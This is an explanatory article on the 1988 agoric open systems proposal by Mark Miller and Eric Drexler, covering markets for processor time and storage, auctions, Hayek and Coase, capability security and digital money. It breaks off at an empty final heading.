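# Agoric open systems: the 1988 proposal for markets inside software

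## What was proposed in 1988, and by whom?

An agoric system is a software system that uses markets to coordinate its parts. Its programs own, price and trade computing resources, chiefly processor time and storage, and charge one another for services. The name comes from *agora*, the Greek word for a meeting place and marketplace. Mark S. Miller, a computer scientist, and K. Eric Drexler, an engineer already widely known for his writing on nanotechnology, proposed the idea in *Markets and Computation* (1988) and two companion papers. They had in mind software that is too large for any one team to plan, runs on many machines, and is written by people with different employers and purposes.

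In their short sketch of such a market, storage space, processor time and other machine resources have owners, who charge programs for using them. Each program passes its costs on to whatever program it serves and may add a royalty as profit. The charges travel up the chain to the person who asked for the work, and that person pays them all.

Suppose a drawing program calls on a separate program to shade a picture. The shading uses processor time worth 3 units and storage worth 1, and the shading program adds a royalty of 1, so it charges the drawing program 5. The drawing program spends another 2 on processor time, adds its own royalty of 1, and charges the user 8. Of those 8 units, 6 go to the owner of the machine and 1 to the owner of each program. If the user owns the machine and both programs, all 8 units return to the user. Miller and Drexler wrote that the currency then only circulates.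 The bookkeeping uses up some computation, but it gives the machine a price for shading, which other programs can take into account when they choose, say, between storing a finished picture and computing it again. Miller and Drexler qualified their claim about this benefit with "one hopes".

They also expected resistance from readers who remembered time-sharing computers, on which people had to beg for machine time to edit a document late at night. *Markets and Computation* rules out a return to that. Programs would pay each other and the machine, but the machine's owner would not have to pay to use it. An idle personal computer might even earn its owner money by doing work for strangers.

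### Objects, messages and open systems

Miller and Drexler call a participant in this market an "object", a term they use more loosely than most programmers do. An object is any program or part of a program that keeps its own state (the data it is working with) and acts by exchanging messages. It can be as small as a few lines of code or as large as an entire running database. A message is a request or a reply, such as a request to look up a name or the address that comes back.

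Encapsulation is the rule that no object can read or change another's contents except through messages. For example, other programs can send a calendar program a message to add an appointment, but they cannot directly change its list of appointments. Programmers had adopted this rule to stop one part of a program from accidentally damaging another. Miller and Drexler wanted to extend it from data to resources, so that each object would hold its own processor time and storage and be responsible for the cost of what it did. Objects could then transfer resources to each other only by consent, as trade requires.

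They use "open system" to mean a distributed system whose evolving programs have different authors and owners with different goals. They took the term from the computer scientist Carl Hewitt. Much of the proposal depends on systems being open in this sense. A team that writes every program can simply make the programs cooperate, and a market may be more trouble than it is worth, but nobody can do that once strangers' programs share machines.

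### The resources for sale

A processor appears to run many programs at once by switching among them very quickly. Each short turn is called a time slice. The scheduler, a part of the operating system, chooses which program gets the next slice. Under a common rule called round robin, programs take turns in a fixed order, regardless of how urgent their work is.

The system also has to allocate storage to each object and choose between main memory, which is fast but scarce, and disk, which is slower but has more room. It recovers storage through garbage collection, which frees the space held by objects that no program in use can reach any longer. For example, a report may refer to a chart, and the chart to a table of figures. If the user deletes the report and nothing else refers to the chart or the table, programs can no longer reach either one, but both still take up space.

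Operating systems and programming languages normally allocate processor time and storage by one general rule for all programs. Miller and Drexler proposed using markets instead. Programs would bid for time slices at auction. Objects would pay rent to landlords for storage, and an object that could not pay would lose its space. This would also handle garbage collection, because an unreachable object has no customers and so no income to pay its rent.

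They started from the second-price sealed-bid auction, in which bids are hidden and the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid. Suppose three programs bid for one time slice. The slice is worth 9 units to a compiler (a program that translates code into a form the machine can run), 6 to a search program and 2 to a backup program, and each program bids its true value. The compiler wins and pays 6, for a gain of 3.

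No bidder could do better by bidding something else. If the compiler lowers its bid to 7, it still wins and still pays 6. If it bids 5, it loses the slice and the gain of 3. The search program could win by bidding 10, but it would then pay 9 for something worth 6. Because the price comes from somebody else's bid, a bidder's own bid decides only whether it wins, so its best bid is what the slice is really worth to it. In a first-price auction, where winners pay their own bids, the compiler would do best to bid slightly over 6, so it would have to guess its rivals' bids. Drexler and Miller (1988), in *Incentive Engineering*, regarded that guessing as wasted effort, whereas estimating the real value of a time slice helps the whole system. They also pointed to laboratory auctions with human bidders, in which the second-price form gave results close to those of an auction with rising open bids,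 and both did better than the first-price form.

### Where the idea came from

Miller came to the subject through Xanadu, a project for worldwide electronic publishing in hypertext (documents joined by links that a reader can follow), which he was working on with Ted Nelson by 1977. Xanadu's readers would pay a royalty each time they read a document, and if the document quoted another, the payment would be split between the two. This was meant to give authors a reason to build on other people's writing. It was also meant to give people a reason to publish guides to the mass of documents, since Xanadu would have no official index. Miller and Drexler named Xanadu as their first exposure to many of the central ideas about markets and computation. While Xanadu's documents were passive data, they suggested that an agoric system could be thought of as a publishing medium for active linked data,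 meaning programs, with a royalty on each use instead of each reading.

Miller told the rest of the story decades later, in an interview published by Agoric, a company he had co-founded. He met Drexler in about 1979 at a conference on space industry in Princeton, where Drexler was presenting a design for solar sails. They talked about hypertext and about a future with computers many orders of magnitude more powerful. They thought central planning could not manage the resources of such a machine. Phil Salin, who went on to build an online marketplace for information, introduced both men to the ideas of the economist Friedrich Hayek, who held that prices let people act on knowledge that no planner could gather. Miller remembers the decisive moment as a conversation in which he was explaining to Drexler why encapsulation was so useful in programming, and Drexler answered that it sounded like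 Hayek's explanation of property rights.

They began work on computational markets in 1983. By the time they published, Miller was at the Xerox Palo Alto Research Center and Drexler was at the MIT Artificial Intelligence Laboratory and a visiting scholar at Stanford. In the acknowledgments of *Markets and Computation*, they thank Hayek above everyone else for the ideas behind the work. The long list of people who made suggestions includes Salin, Milton Friedman, Marvin Minsky and the economist Robin Hanson.

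All three papers appeared in *The Ecology of Computation* (1988), edited by Bernardo Huberman. The same book contains Hewitt's essay on open systems and chapters on operating systems, programming languages and machine learning that Miller and Drexler draw on throughout. They added the idea of a market to work on decentralized computing that other people already had well under way.

### What each paper does

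*Markets and Computation* is the central paper and covers the whole idea. It begins with the protections a computer must enforce before anything can be owned, moves on to the agents that would buy and sell on an object's behalf, and ends with a software industry that earns its money from use. Miller and Drexler acknowledged that a computer is not much like an economy in its details. They wrote that memory is a bit like land, or perhaps like a raw material. Several of the differences they listed favor the computer. A programmer can copy a specialized "worker" almost instantly, and a computer can make a rule impossible to break, whereas a legal system can only punish people for breaking it.

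*Incentive Engineering*, with Drexler as first author, contains the algorithms. For both processor scheduling and storage management, it gives what Drexler and Miller called initial market strategies, which are simple default rules for buying or selling that get a market started and may later be replaced. They compared these rules to scaffolding. The rules had to do the ordinary work of an operating system reliably while also producing prices that reflect real costs, so that more sophisticated programs could base their decisions on those prices. Economists already had a literature on designing rules of this kind, called mechanism design, but Miller said in the Agoric interview that he and Drexler had not known of it.

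The third paper, *Comparative Ecology* (Miller and Drexler 1988), is the most speculative. Miller and Drexler asked what sort of environment would lead programs to evolve toward usefulness. They compared biological ecosystems, markets, a computer tournament of game-playing strategies, and EURISKO, a program by the AI researcher Douglas Lenat in which rules of thumb modified one another. They judged markets the best of these, but described many of the paper's points as initial hypotheses that still needed testing. They recommended testing them by running a system and opening it to outside contributors.

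### Earlier systems with bids in them

In 1968, twenty years before the proposal, Ivan Sutherland described an auction in which the users of a shared computer bid on paper for specific blocks of time. They bid with tokens, and users with higher priority received more of them. A higher bid displaced a lower one, and a user who lost a popular hour could look for a cheaper one at a less desirable time. Miller and Drexler credited the scheme with allocating time more efficiently, because the price of an hour moved with demand. They objected that users could neither trade tokens with each other nor lower a bid once they had made it.

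In a more recent system, the machines did the bidding themselves. Malone, Fikes and Howard (1983), in *Enterprise*, presented a scheduler for a network of personal workstations that uses no prices or payments. To assign a task, a computer broadcasts a request for bids. The available machines reply with estimates of when they could finish, and the task generally goes to the machine with the earliest estimate.

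Miller and Drexler used an example to show that priorities leave out how much each job gains from each machine. Two machines are available, a fast Vax 780 with an attached array processor (extra hardware for bulk arithmetic) and a slower Vax 750 without one. Two jobs are waiting, a high-priority theorem prover and a lower-priority simulation of fluid flow. Both would run faster on the 780, but the simulation would gain enormously from the array processor, while the theorem prover would gain little from the faster machine. Enterprise gives the 780 to the theorem prover because of its priority. In a market, the simulation would offer next to nothing for the 750, so its price would fall and it would be a bargain for the theorem prover. If the prover were already running on the 780, the simulation could pay it to move. Malone acknowledged that prices might be a useful addition to his framework.

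The two sides disagreed more deeply about trust. Malone had argued elsewhere that programs, unlike human traders, can be built not to exploit each other, so a market of programs would not need to guard against cheating. Miller and Drexler accepted this for programs written by a single author or team, but in an open system they expected programs to reflect their authors' opportunistic motives toward one another.

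They concluded that earlier work had used the marketplace as a metaphor and hardly ever as a real model. Designers had noticed patterns that arise in markets, such as competitive bidding, and had programmed copies of them. The copies left out the ownership and free exchange that produce those patterns, and so lacked the ability to adapt. They considered even a factory scheduler that set prices internally, and could fit an order of 150 processing steps onto 90 resources in under a minute, to be a simulation of a market. This criticism fits Enterprise better than Sutherland's auction, which had real scarcity and real prices. However, his users could not resell what they bought, and they were people filling in a sheet of paper, so programs took no part in the trading.

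### A design without a running system

Miller and Drexler published designs and arguments for agoric systems but had no system of their own to show. *Incentive Engineering* offers its algorithms as a proof of concept "or at least evidence-of-concept". Its appendix includes code that an object short of rent money would use to ask other objects for help, with a note that the code had never been run. Miller and Drexler knew of no programming language for open systems that let objects own and trade basic resources in the way they required. They suggested that machines that distrust each other could keep their money in accounts at a third machine acting as a bank, and they knew of no secure way to do without such a bank. Miller later said that they had assumed secure electronic money and very small payments without really exploring how to achieve them.

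They asked why, if the idea was so good, nobody had built it. Part of their answer was that nobody had yet needed it badly. Better programming tools kept extending what one person, or a few people who trusted each other, could manage, and in small systems the accounting would use more resources than it saved. They thought culture had also played a part, since the large computer networks of the time served universities and government, where people who write useful software are rewarded with reputation. These explanations are consistent with markets becoming worthwhile as systems grow, but also with their never becoming worthwhile, and argument alone could not settle which. A test in working software came a few years later, when Waldspurger, Hogg, Huberman and colleagues (1992) reported on *Spawn*, a market they had built to put idle workstations to use.

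## Why would a large software system need prices?

Miller and Drexler argued for prices on the ground that no single person or program knows enough to run a large system well. *Markets and Computation* makes the case in ordinary prose, with long quotations from Hayek, but the argument has five premises:

1. Thousands of programmers, and the programs they write, each hold a small part of the knowledge of trade-offs, such as when it pays to use up storage to save time.
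2. A central scheduler cannot gather that knowledge cheaply.
3. Prices summarize it.
4. Objects can act on prices.
5. The gain from better decisions exceeds the overhead of running a market.

The conclusion depends on all five premises. If the knowledge is dispersed and hard to collect, that is a reason to leave decisions to individual programs, but prices are only one way to coordinate those decisions.

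In 1988 the argument that knowledge is dispersed rested partly on the variety of machines. Miller and Drexler listed hypercubes, vector supercomputers, neural-net simulators and millions of personal computers, linked by everything from satellites to people carrying floppy disks. A job that suited one machine might run badly on another, and whoever wrote the job was more likely to know this than whoever wrote the operating system. Miller and Drexler expected any fixed set of general rules for assigning jobs to these machines to be grossly inefficient.

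### What Hayek claimed

Hayek (1937), in *Economics and Knowledge*, complained that economists explained how markets reach a balance by assuming that everybody knew everything relevant. He thought the real question was how people who each have only bits of knowledge bring about a state in which prices correspond to costs. A director would need all of those people's combined knowledge to bring about the same state deliberately. Hayek called this the problem of the division of knowledge, by analogy with the division of labor.

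He did not solve the problem in that essay. He took from experience that prices tend to correspond to costs, and he admitted that he could not say exactly what conditions let people acquire the knowledge they need. He also pointed out that a market can settle down because some people never learn the facts that would have changed their plans.

Hayek gave his better-known answer eight years later, in *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945), which is about what he called knowledge of the particular circumstances of time and place. One of his examples is a shipper who earns a living by finding cargo for half-empty steamers. A planning board could not get such knowledge from statistics, because statisticians have to lump together things that differ in location or quality, and the decision may depend on those differences.

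Hayek then asked how much such people need to know about the rest of the economy, and answered with the example of tin. Suppose tin becomes scarcer, because somebody has found a new use for it or because a mine has closed. Its price rises. People who use tin don't need to know which of these happened, or where. They use less of it, some switch to substitutes, the price of the substitutes rises, and the adjustment spreads to people who have never heard of the original cause. Hayek was impressed that tens of thousands of people would move in the right direction without an order from anyone, though he did not think the adjustments were perfect.

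In the same essay he conceded that even a single mind that knew every fact about a small economy would not work through all the consequences each time something changed. It would give each scarce resource a number showing how much depended on it, and use those numbers to make small adjustments. This matters for software because it shows that prices have two uses. They can shorten a calculation for somebody who already has the facts. They can also carry information between people who do not, and only this second use requires a market.

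In a 1968 lecture, *Competition as a Discovery Procedure*, Hayek (2002) also argued that competition is worth having only where nobody knows the outcome in advance, just as a race would be pointless if everyone knew the winner. On this view, people find out by competing which goods are scarce and how valuable they are, and no list of these facts exists beforehand for anyone to collect. Hayek accepted that nobody can therefore measure how many of the useful facts competition has found, since that would require already knowing them all. The most anyone can do is compare societies that use competition with societies that do not.

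Ways of allocating resources are easier to test in software than in a society. An engineer can run the same jobs under different schedulers and see which does better, even if nobody knows the best possible schedule.

### Two decisions that prices could improve

Programs often cache a result, meaning that they keep it in memory in case somebody asks for it again. Miller and Drexler gave a rule for when to do this. A program should keep the result whenever

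cost of storage < rate of requests × cost of recomputing

where the storage cost and the request rate cover the same period. The rule leaves out the small cost of caching itself and of making the decision.

Suppose other programs ask a program for a certain result 10 times an hour, and the processor time to compute it costs 2 units each time. Recomputing it for every request would cost 20 units an hour. If storing the result costs 12 units an hour, the program should store it and save 8. If demand for memory then rises and its price doubles, storage costs 24, and it becomes cheaper to delete the result and recompute it. Another result with the same size and computing cost but 30 requests an hour would cost 60 units an hour to recompute, so it stays in memory at either price. The higher price therefore frees the memory that was saving less processor time. If the price of processor time later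 doubles too, recomputing the first result will cost 40 units an hour, and it will be worth storing again.

As with tin, the program does not need information about why memory became scarce. It does need an estimate of future requests, which it is better placed to make than the operating system. A common fixed rule for caches discards whatever has gone unused for longest. That rule does not account for how long a result would take to recompute, so it may discard one that took an hour to produce and keep one that took a millisecond.

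Miller and Drexler's other example is the theorem prover and the fluid simulation that compete for the fast Vax 780 and the slower 750. They gave no figures, but invented ones make it easier to see what a priority rule misses. Suppose each job is worth the following number of units to its owner:

| Job | On the 780 | On the 750 |
|---|---|---|
| Theorem prover (higher priority) | 50 | 45 |
| Fluid simulation | 40 | 5 |

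A priority rule gives the faster machine, the 780, to the theorem prover and leaves the 750 to the simulation. The two jobs together are then worth 50 + 5 = 55, whereas swapping them would make them worth 45 + 40 = 85. In a market, the theorem prover would pay at most 5 units extra for the 780, while the simulation would pay up to 35 extra. If the 780 costs 20 and the 750 costs 2, the theorem prover gains 43 on the 750 and only 30 on the 780, so it chooses the 750. The simulation gains 20 on the 780 and 3 on the 750, so it chooses the 780. If the theorem prover is already running on the 780, the simulation can offer it between 5 and 35 units to move, and both will gain as long as the move itself uses few resources.

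The example shows that one number per job is too little information. A scheduler that knew all four numbers in the table could find the better arrangement by addition, so the example alone doesn't show that the system needs a market. But accurate numbers are hard to get. If the two jobs belong to strangers and the scheduler merely asks, the owner of the theorem prover has good reason to report that the 780 is worth 500. Prices discourage this exaggeration because a program has to pay for what it requests.

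### Could a computer do the planning?

Economists had argued for decades about whether a planner could get the numbers needed to allocate resources before the question reached software. Ludwig von Mises, who began the dispute around 1920, held that planners could not calculate rationally without markets, because they would have no prices that reflected real scarcity. Bowles (2022), in *Frederick Hayek's economy of knowledge*, recounts the reply from Enrico Barone, Oskar Lange and Abba Lerner that prices are implicit in any problem of making the best use of limited means, with or without a market. If one more block of memory would let a system do 3 more units of useful work, the implicit price of a block is 3 units of work.

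In 1939 the Soviet mathematician Leonid Kantorovich developed linear programming, which gave planners a way to calculate such prices. By the 1940s, Bowles writes, the planners appeared to have won, and even Joseph Schumpeter, who opposed socialism, had conceded that there was nothing wrong with its pure theory. Bowles taught linear programming to future planners in Havana in the late 1960s and used it to advise Cuba's sugar ministry.

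Lange returned to the subject in a 1967 essay, *The Computer and the Market*, writing that an electronic computer could now solve the equations in less than a second and that the market looked like a calculating device from before the electronic age. Miller and Drexler discussed a program fairly close to what he had in mind, a factory scheduler by Harris, Yu and Harris. Each order has a utility function, a formula that scores possible schedules according to the order's needs and deadlines. The orders own nothing, but the program uses these formulas to set prices internally. It improves the schedule in small steps until no order can do better without another doing worse. Nobody knows a fast general method for finding the best schedule, but the program's results were very good by most conventional measures.

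Hayek's answer to Schumpeter also applies to Lange's computer. Someone could derive the values of labor and materials from what consumers want only if they also knew all the conditions of supply, and nobody does. A faster computer speeds up the calculation but doesn't collect the facts. In the 1968 lecture, Hayek granted that if someone could gather all the knowledge that anybody had or could acquire and enter it into a computer, the economy could produce more than a market does. He also granted that the discovery procedure was costly, but he objected to judging the market against a standard that nobody knew how to reach.

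This answer is weaker for programs than for people. Much of what Hayek's shipper knows is a knack for noticing opportunities, which he could not write down for a planning board, whereas the information in a program is already machine-readable. An operating system can also measure a lot directly, including how long each job runs, how much memory it uses and how often other programs call it. A modern version of Lange's argument would replace his equations with machine learning. A model trained on a system's records could predict which job will benefit from which machine and learn a different pattern for each kind of job, so Miller and Drexler's complaint about fixed general rules would not apply.

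Two kinds of knowledge would still be hard for such a model to get. One is how much a user would give up to have an answer now instead of tomorrow. Records of a free service contain little evidence of this, because its users never had to give up anything. The other is what programs really need when their owners want more than their share. If a scheduler gives memory to programs that appear to need it, an owner can make a program touch memory it has no use for. Charging rent for memory makes that trick expensive. The premise that knowledge is hard to gather centrally therefore holds up well for what people want and for programs written by strangers. It is much weaker for technical facts about how programs run, which include much of what gave the two Vax machines different values.

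The proposal also attracted economists who knew this debate well. Don Lavoie had published a history of it in 1985, arguing that Hayek's side had been misunderstood. In 1990 he, Howard Baetjer and William Tulloh wrote *High-Tech Hayekians*, an essay that introduced the work on agoric systems to other economists. They described programmers who had used Hayek's economics as a guide to designing software, and suggested topics on which the two fields could learn from each other, such as computer simulations of market processes. The essay proposed research but did not test the argument. The three economists mainly hoped that computing would help them study markets, whereas Miller and Drexler wanted to use markets in computing.

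### What a price leaves out

An object needs very little knowledge to act on a price. Miller and Drexler's basic rule is that a producer should sell a service only if it brings in more than the inputs cost. The shading program passes this test because its inputs cost 4 units and it charges 5. If it could charge only 3, other programs would have better uses for the same resources. The rule is easy to program, though to trade well, objects also have to choose suppliers and avoid being cheated.

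A program that follows the default buying rules in *Incentive Engineering* pursues its task whatever the cost. If every program used these rules, the market would have prices, but no program would respond to them. Drexler and Miller acknowledged that prices will make sense only if some objects in the system will delay or give up work that costs more than it is worth.

A different problem arises when a program needs several resources at once. Suppose a simulation needs a processor and a block of memory together. The pair is worth 10 units to it, and either one alone is worth nothing. A search program can use the processor to recompute its results or the memory to store them. Either resource is worth 7 units to it, and having both adds nothing. The best arrangement gives both resources to the simulation, for a total value of 10 instead of 7.

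No pair of prices will bring this about. Each resource must cost at least 7 to keep the search program from buying it, but then the pair costs at least 14, which the simulation will not pay. If the prices are lower, the search program buys the cheaper resource and the other goes unsold. The price of the unsold one falls until the search program switches to it, and then the price of the first falls. This continues until the pair costs less than 10 and the simulation tries to buy both again. If the simulation bids for the two separately, it may also win only one and have paid for something useless.

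Auctioneers can avoid this problem by accepting bids for packages of resources. Someone then has to work out which combination of bids is best, and even 10 resources can form 1,023 possible packages. Prices were supposed to make this kind of central calculation unnecessary, although the bidders would still supply the values. So the claim that prices summarize what programs need to know is true for resources that programs can use one at a time, but only partly true for the rest.

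Prices may also mislead because people try to learn from them. Samuel Bowles, Alan Kirman and Rajiv Sethi made this argument in *Friedrich Hayek and the Market Algorithm* (2017), which they summarized for VoxEU. They admire Hayek's account of the market as a system for processing information, but reject his assumption that profit-seeking traders will on average stabilize the market. When the price of an asset rises, other people may infer that somebody well informed is buying. They buy too and hold on, hoping for a further rise. Their purchases push the price up again, which looks like more evidence. The price can move far from real scarcity even if each buyer acts sensibly on the information available.

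Bowles and his coauthors wrote about human economies, especially finance, but the same thing could happen in a market for storage. A program might respond to rising rents by leasing memory it does not yet need. Rents would then rise further, and the caching rule would lead other programs to delete results worth keeping. Programs cannot hoard processor time, because an unused time slice is gone, but they could hoard rights to future time slices, which Miller and Drexler also wanted objects to trade.

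### Firms inside software

In his 1937 article *The Nature of the Firm*, Ronald Coase asked why, if prices are so useful, most people spend their working day taking instructions from a manager. A firm that directs production this way would not survive if it were always less efficient than a set of freelance traders. Coase quoted the economist D. H. Robertson, who compared firms to lumps of butter in a pail of buttermilk.

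Coase's theory explains both when to trade and when not to, because using a market has costs. Dourado's *The Nature of the Firm*, a commentary on Coase's article, lists the costs of discovering the relevant prices and of negotiating contracts that provide for every contingency. Miller and Drexler added the costs of advertising, accounting and establishing trust. Bylund (2014) traces Coase's theory to the debate over socialist planning and suggests that one could read it as a defense of planning.

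Miller and Drexler accepted this and applied it to their own proposal. They expected computational markets to consist of "islands of central direction in a sea of trade". Small objects would form the equivalent of firms, with simple rules for dividing the income. An object would have to exceed one size threshold to keep its own accounts and a higher one to negotiate for itself.

To illustrate the thresholds with made-up figures, suppose that better decisions save 5% of the work in a typical request, recording a charge takes 1 microsecond, and negotiating a price takes 100 microseconds.

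- A request that takes 10 microseconds can save only half a microsecond, so it is not worth even recording.
- A request that takes 1,000 microseconds can save 50. It pays to keep accounts, which a planner can use, but not to negotiate.
- A request that takes a full second can save 50,000 microseconds, and the cost of negotiating hardly matters.

Most calls between parts of a program are of the first sort. The market would begin at the boundary of something much larger, such as a database or an engineering simulation.

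Miller and Drexler also described ways to lower the overhead of accounting, including a scheme from Terry Stanley called post-facto simulation. A group of objects would keep no accounts while doing real work, only rough statistics. At night, when processor time was cheap, they would simulate the day's work with detailed accounting and daytime prices, and could then choose better data structures for the next day. This would avoid detailed accounting during busy hours, but it would help only if the next day resembled the last.

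The thresholds answer Coase's question in principle, but they limit the overhead premise to transactions above some size, which neither paper gives. *Incentive Engineering* called the right minimum scale an open question that market success would have to settle. In 2005, *Markets are Dead, Long Live Markets* called it surprising that no system for allocating resources by market was available, commercially or free. It attributed this to system designers' continuing doubts about whether the economic approach was worth using.

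### When one owner runs everything

Two of the five premises weaken if one company owns the machines and employs everyone who writes the programs. Miller and Drexler accepted that a system whose programs trust each other could work in limited contexts, "roughly speaking, within a single firm". That is a large exception, because some firms have thousands of programmers and very many machines.

The premise about gathering knowledge weakens most when the system has a single owner. The owner can inspect every program, require programmers to state what their jobs need, and punish those who exaggerate. The owner can also install a scheduler that learns from records, with less worry that programmers will write programs to deceive it. The overhead premise weakens too, because a market offers a smaller gain over a well-informed scheduler. But knowledge is still dispersed among the programmers, and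 prices summarize it about as well as before.

Hayek's lecture gives another reason to treat the two cases separately. An organization's managers can judge any decision by its one ranking of purposes, but a market serves people with different and conflicting purposes, so it has no single total to maximize. The sum of 85 for the two Vax machines is a sensible target if one laboratory owns both jobs. If strangers own them, the sum means only that the simulation's owner could pay the theorem prover's owner enough to satisfy them both.

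A single owner does not automatically get honest information, however. Bowles points out that in economic models of the firm, starting with one Herbert Simon published in 1951, owners and managers face the same kind of problem as a socialist planner. An employer does not know how hard an employee works. Similarly, the head of a computing center may not know which department's job is really urgent, and each department has a reason to call its own job urgent.

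Prices can help here without a full market. The owner can control priorities by setting each department's budget, and let the departments decide what to spend it on. Sutherland's auction of computer time, with tokens handed out by priority, worked much like this.

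## How does encapsulation turn into property?

A program can spend a budget on processor time only if other programs cannot take the time it has bought. Miller and Drexler therefore needed something like property inside a computer, and they argued that programmers had already built part of it. *Markets and Computation* compares the first programs to Robinson Crusoe, alone on his island. As programs grew, programmers divided them into subroutines that shared data, and one subroutine would change the data in ways that another's programmer had not expected. Encapsulation prevents this kind of accident.

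Hayek wrote in 1960 that the law gives each person a known range of decisions so that people can make the fullest use of what they know. Miller and Drexler rewrote his sentence with objects in place of people and encapsulation in place of the law. They concluded that computer science had "reinvented the notion of property rights".

In the interview with Agoric, Miller explained the parallel between encapsulation and property in terms of plans. People mostly plan without knowing what others are planning, and two plans that rely on the same resource can ruin each other. A farmer with exclusive use of a field can plan next year's crop without asking what the neighbors intend. Encapsulation gives programmers the same freedom with their data.

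In ordinary programming, encapsulation is only partly like property. Owners can usually keep other people out, sell what they own, and keep the income. Encapsulation kept other objects out, but it gave an object nothing to sell and no income. Miller and Drexler acknowledged that protecting plans had been the only motive for encapsulation until then. In an agoric system, it would also let objects keep what they earned.

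### Information, access and resources

Miller and Drexler wanted a computer to protect three things, and to let objects transfer each of them by consent.

| | Protection stops an object from | Transfer lets an object |
|---|---|---|
| Information | reading or altering another's contents | send data and answers in messages |
| Access | contacting objects it has no right to contact | introduce one object to another |
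| Resources | using up another's processor time or storage | buy and sell time and storage |

A determined programmer can often get around ordinary encapsulation. Miller thinks companies can tolerate this because they choose whom to admit and can discipline anyone who abuses the system. Strangers who share a system need protection that also works against deliberate attacks. Without it, Miller and Drexler expected people to steal valuable code, and objects could not depend on each other's future behavior or even their own.

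To protect access, they adopted capability security, which some operating systems already used. A capability is an unforgeable reference that both names an object and gives the right to send it messages. Under the 1988 rules, object A can gain a capability for object B in only three ways:

- A's creator already has the capability and builds it into A.
- An object that already has the capability sends it to A in a message.
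- A creates B.

Suppose an accounting program creates a ledger. At first, only the accounting program has a capability for the ledger. It then creates a report program and builds the capability into it, so the report program can read the ledger. A game on the same machine cannot contact the ledger, even if the game's author knows that it exists, because no object has sent the game the capability. The ledger can therefore accept messages without checking whether their senders are legitimate. Without this protection, every object would have to check every message it received, and the overhead would be too great for small objects.

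Capabilities differ from property because an object keeps its own copy of a capability after sending it to another object, whereas someone who sells a house loses the right to enter it. To sell something exclusively, objects need an extra arrangement, such as a registry that records the current owner and ignores messages from the previous one.

### Why an interpreter cannot add the protection later

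An interpreter is a program that runs other programs. Programmers can write an interpreter for almost any language in almost any other, so it may seem they could make an insecure system safe by running a secure language on top of it.

Suppose a system lets every program write to any address in memory. An interpreter for a secure language runs on this system, and it runs two objects, a bank and a shop. The shop cannot change the bank's balances because the language has no instruction for doing so. But another program running directly on the machine can overwrite the memory where the interpreter stores the balances.

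Miller and Drexler explained that security depends on what programs cannot do, and an interpreter does not restrict programs running outside it. It protects the bank only if every program on the machine has to run inside it. The protection must therefore come from the operating system, or from a language that nobody on the machine can bypass. Programmers could still use any language inside their own objects, as long as the system enforced the boundaries between them.

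### Processor time as a commons

A program can also harm others without touching their data. Under round-robin scheduling, two programs each get half of the processor's time. If one of them spawns eight more processes, the time is split ten ways, so that program and its new processes get 90% and the other program's share falls from 50% to 10%.

If the first program responds by spawning eight processes of its own, each side again gets half the processor time. But the machine now has to switch among 18 processes and hold them all in memory, and whichever side cuts back alone will lose processor time. Miller and Drexler described the processor under round robin as a commons, like a shared pasture where each herder gains by adding animals and the grass is overgrazed.

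If each of the two programs owns half of the time slices, the eight new processes have to share their creator's half. Each of those nine processes gets about 5.6% of the total, and the other program still has 50%.

A fixed quota for each program would achieve the same without a market, but trade helps when needs change. A program that works only at night could sell its daytime slices, for instance in the processor auction that Miller and Drexler proposed. They pointed to an operating system design by Artsy in which the protected core only checks and transfers ownership, while ordinary programs outside it do the scheduling by exchanging slices of a particular processor. Miller and Drexler regretted that the design did not yet suit networks of machines.

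Miller and Drexler also suggested more flexible rights. A program with a deadline might buy 20 milliseconds of processor time at some point in the next second, instead of a specific slice. This should be cheaper, because the seller can fit other customers around it. An honest seller would sell only as many of these rights as it was sure it could honor.

### Prices and other interfaces

An interface is the part of a program that other programs rely on. A lookup table's interface might be that it accepts a name and returns an address. Its author can change how it stores the addresses without breaking other programs. But the interface does not include how much time or memory a lookup takes. To find out, a programmer has to measure lookups or study the table's code and any code it calls.

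Miller and Drexler proposed prices as the interface for cost. Suppose the table charges 4 units for a lookup, a price that covers everything it pays to other objects. Its author finds a more compact design and lowers the price to 3. Programs that use the table can compare the new price with a rival's without any information about the design.

A price is a less complete interface than a message protocol. Two tables may both charge 3 units for a lookup, but one may take a millisecond and the other an hour, so a buyer also needs a promise about speed. Prices also change with demand. A program tested when a lookup cost 3 units may have to pay 30 on a busy day, even though the form of the request stays the same.

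Miller later returned to interfaces in *Institutions as Abstraction Boundaries* (2006), which he co-wrote with Bill Tulloh, one of the three economists behind *High-Tech Hayekians*. Tulloh and Miller argued that Hayek and his followers had concentrated on abstract rules and prices and largely neglected everyday institutions such as store fronts and standardized contracts. They compared these institutions to what programmers call abstraction boundaries, interfaces that stay the same while the people or programs on either side change.

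In Liberty Matters' *Lachmann on Fundamental and Secondary Institutions* (2018), Tulloh gives the example of Claire, who wants to send her mother a birthday card. By luck she meets Paul, who specializes in delivering birthday cards from Claire to Claire's mother. Their plans fit together perfectly, but Paul can't help if she wants to write to her sister. A post office takes any envelope from any sender to any address, so it serves even plans that nobody has thought of yet. It can also change how it delivers letters without disrupting the people who post them.

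In *The Coherence and Flexibility of the Institutional Order*, Tulloh and Miller match encapsulation to property, and abstraction boundaries to institutions like the post office. Property stops people's plans from interfering with each other, but people also need familiar ways to combine them. The legal scholar Henry Smith describes property law in similar terms in *The Economics of Property Law* (2015). He says it separates activities into clusters around things, so that people can deal with each cluster partly in isolation.

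This later work supports the parallel with property but weakens the case for a market. If good boundaries and interfaces provide most of the benefit, programmers can get it before any object charges another. Miller came close to this view in the Agoric interview, where he said that prices were not the important early step and that the richness of modern software rested largely on informal, insecure encapsulation.

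### Money and banks

If a system protects the ownership of tokens, objects can use them as money. Within one machine, the system can issue a currency and stop objects from creating more of it, which would also help keep out parasitic programs.

Money is harder to secure between machines that distrust each other, because data is easy to copy. If 10 units of money were just a file, a program could send the same file to two sellers, and neither seller would know about the other. Miller and Drexler therefore needed a bank, a third machine that both sides trust. The buyer asks the bank to move 10 units to the seller's account, and the seller provides the service once the bank confirms the transfer. Each confirmation adds overhead, so two objects that often trade with each other have a reason to build up trust and check less frequently.

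Miller and Drexler expected several local currencies with exchange rates between them, not a single standard one. Hayek had similarly proposed that private currencies should compete. If a local currency failed, its customers would move to others. But anyone still holding it would lose money, and programs would have to convert prices before comparing them.

Blockchains later let computers whose operators don't trust each other maintain a shared record of who owns what, without relying on any single bank. Miller, who had not foreseen this, describes a blockchain as a computer built "out of agreement" instead of hardware, and as one node in a larger network.

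### How this property differs from the legal kind

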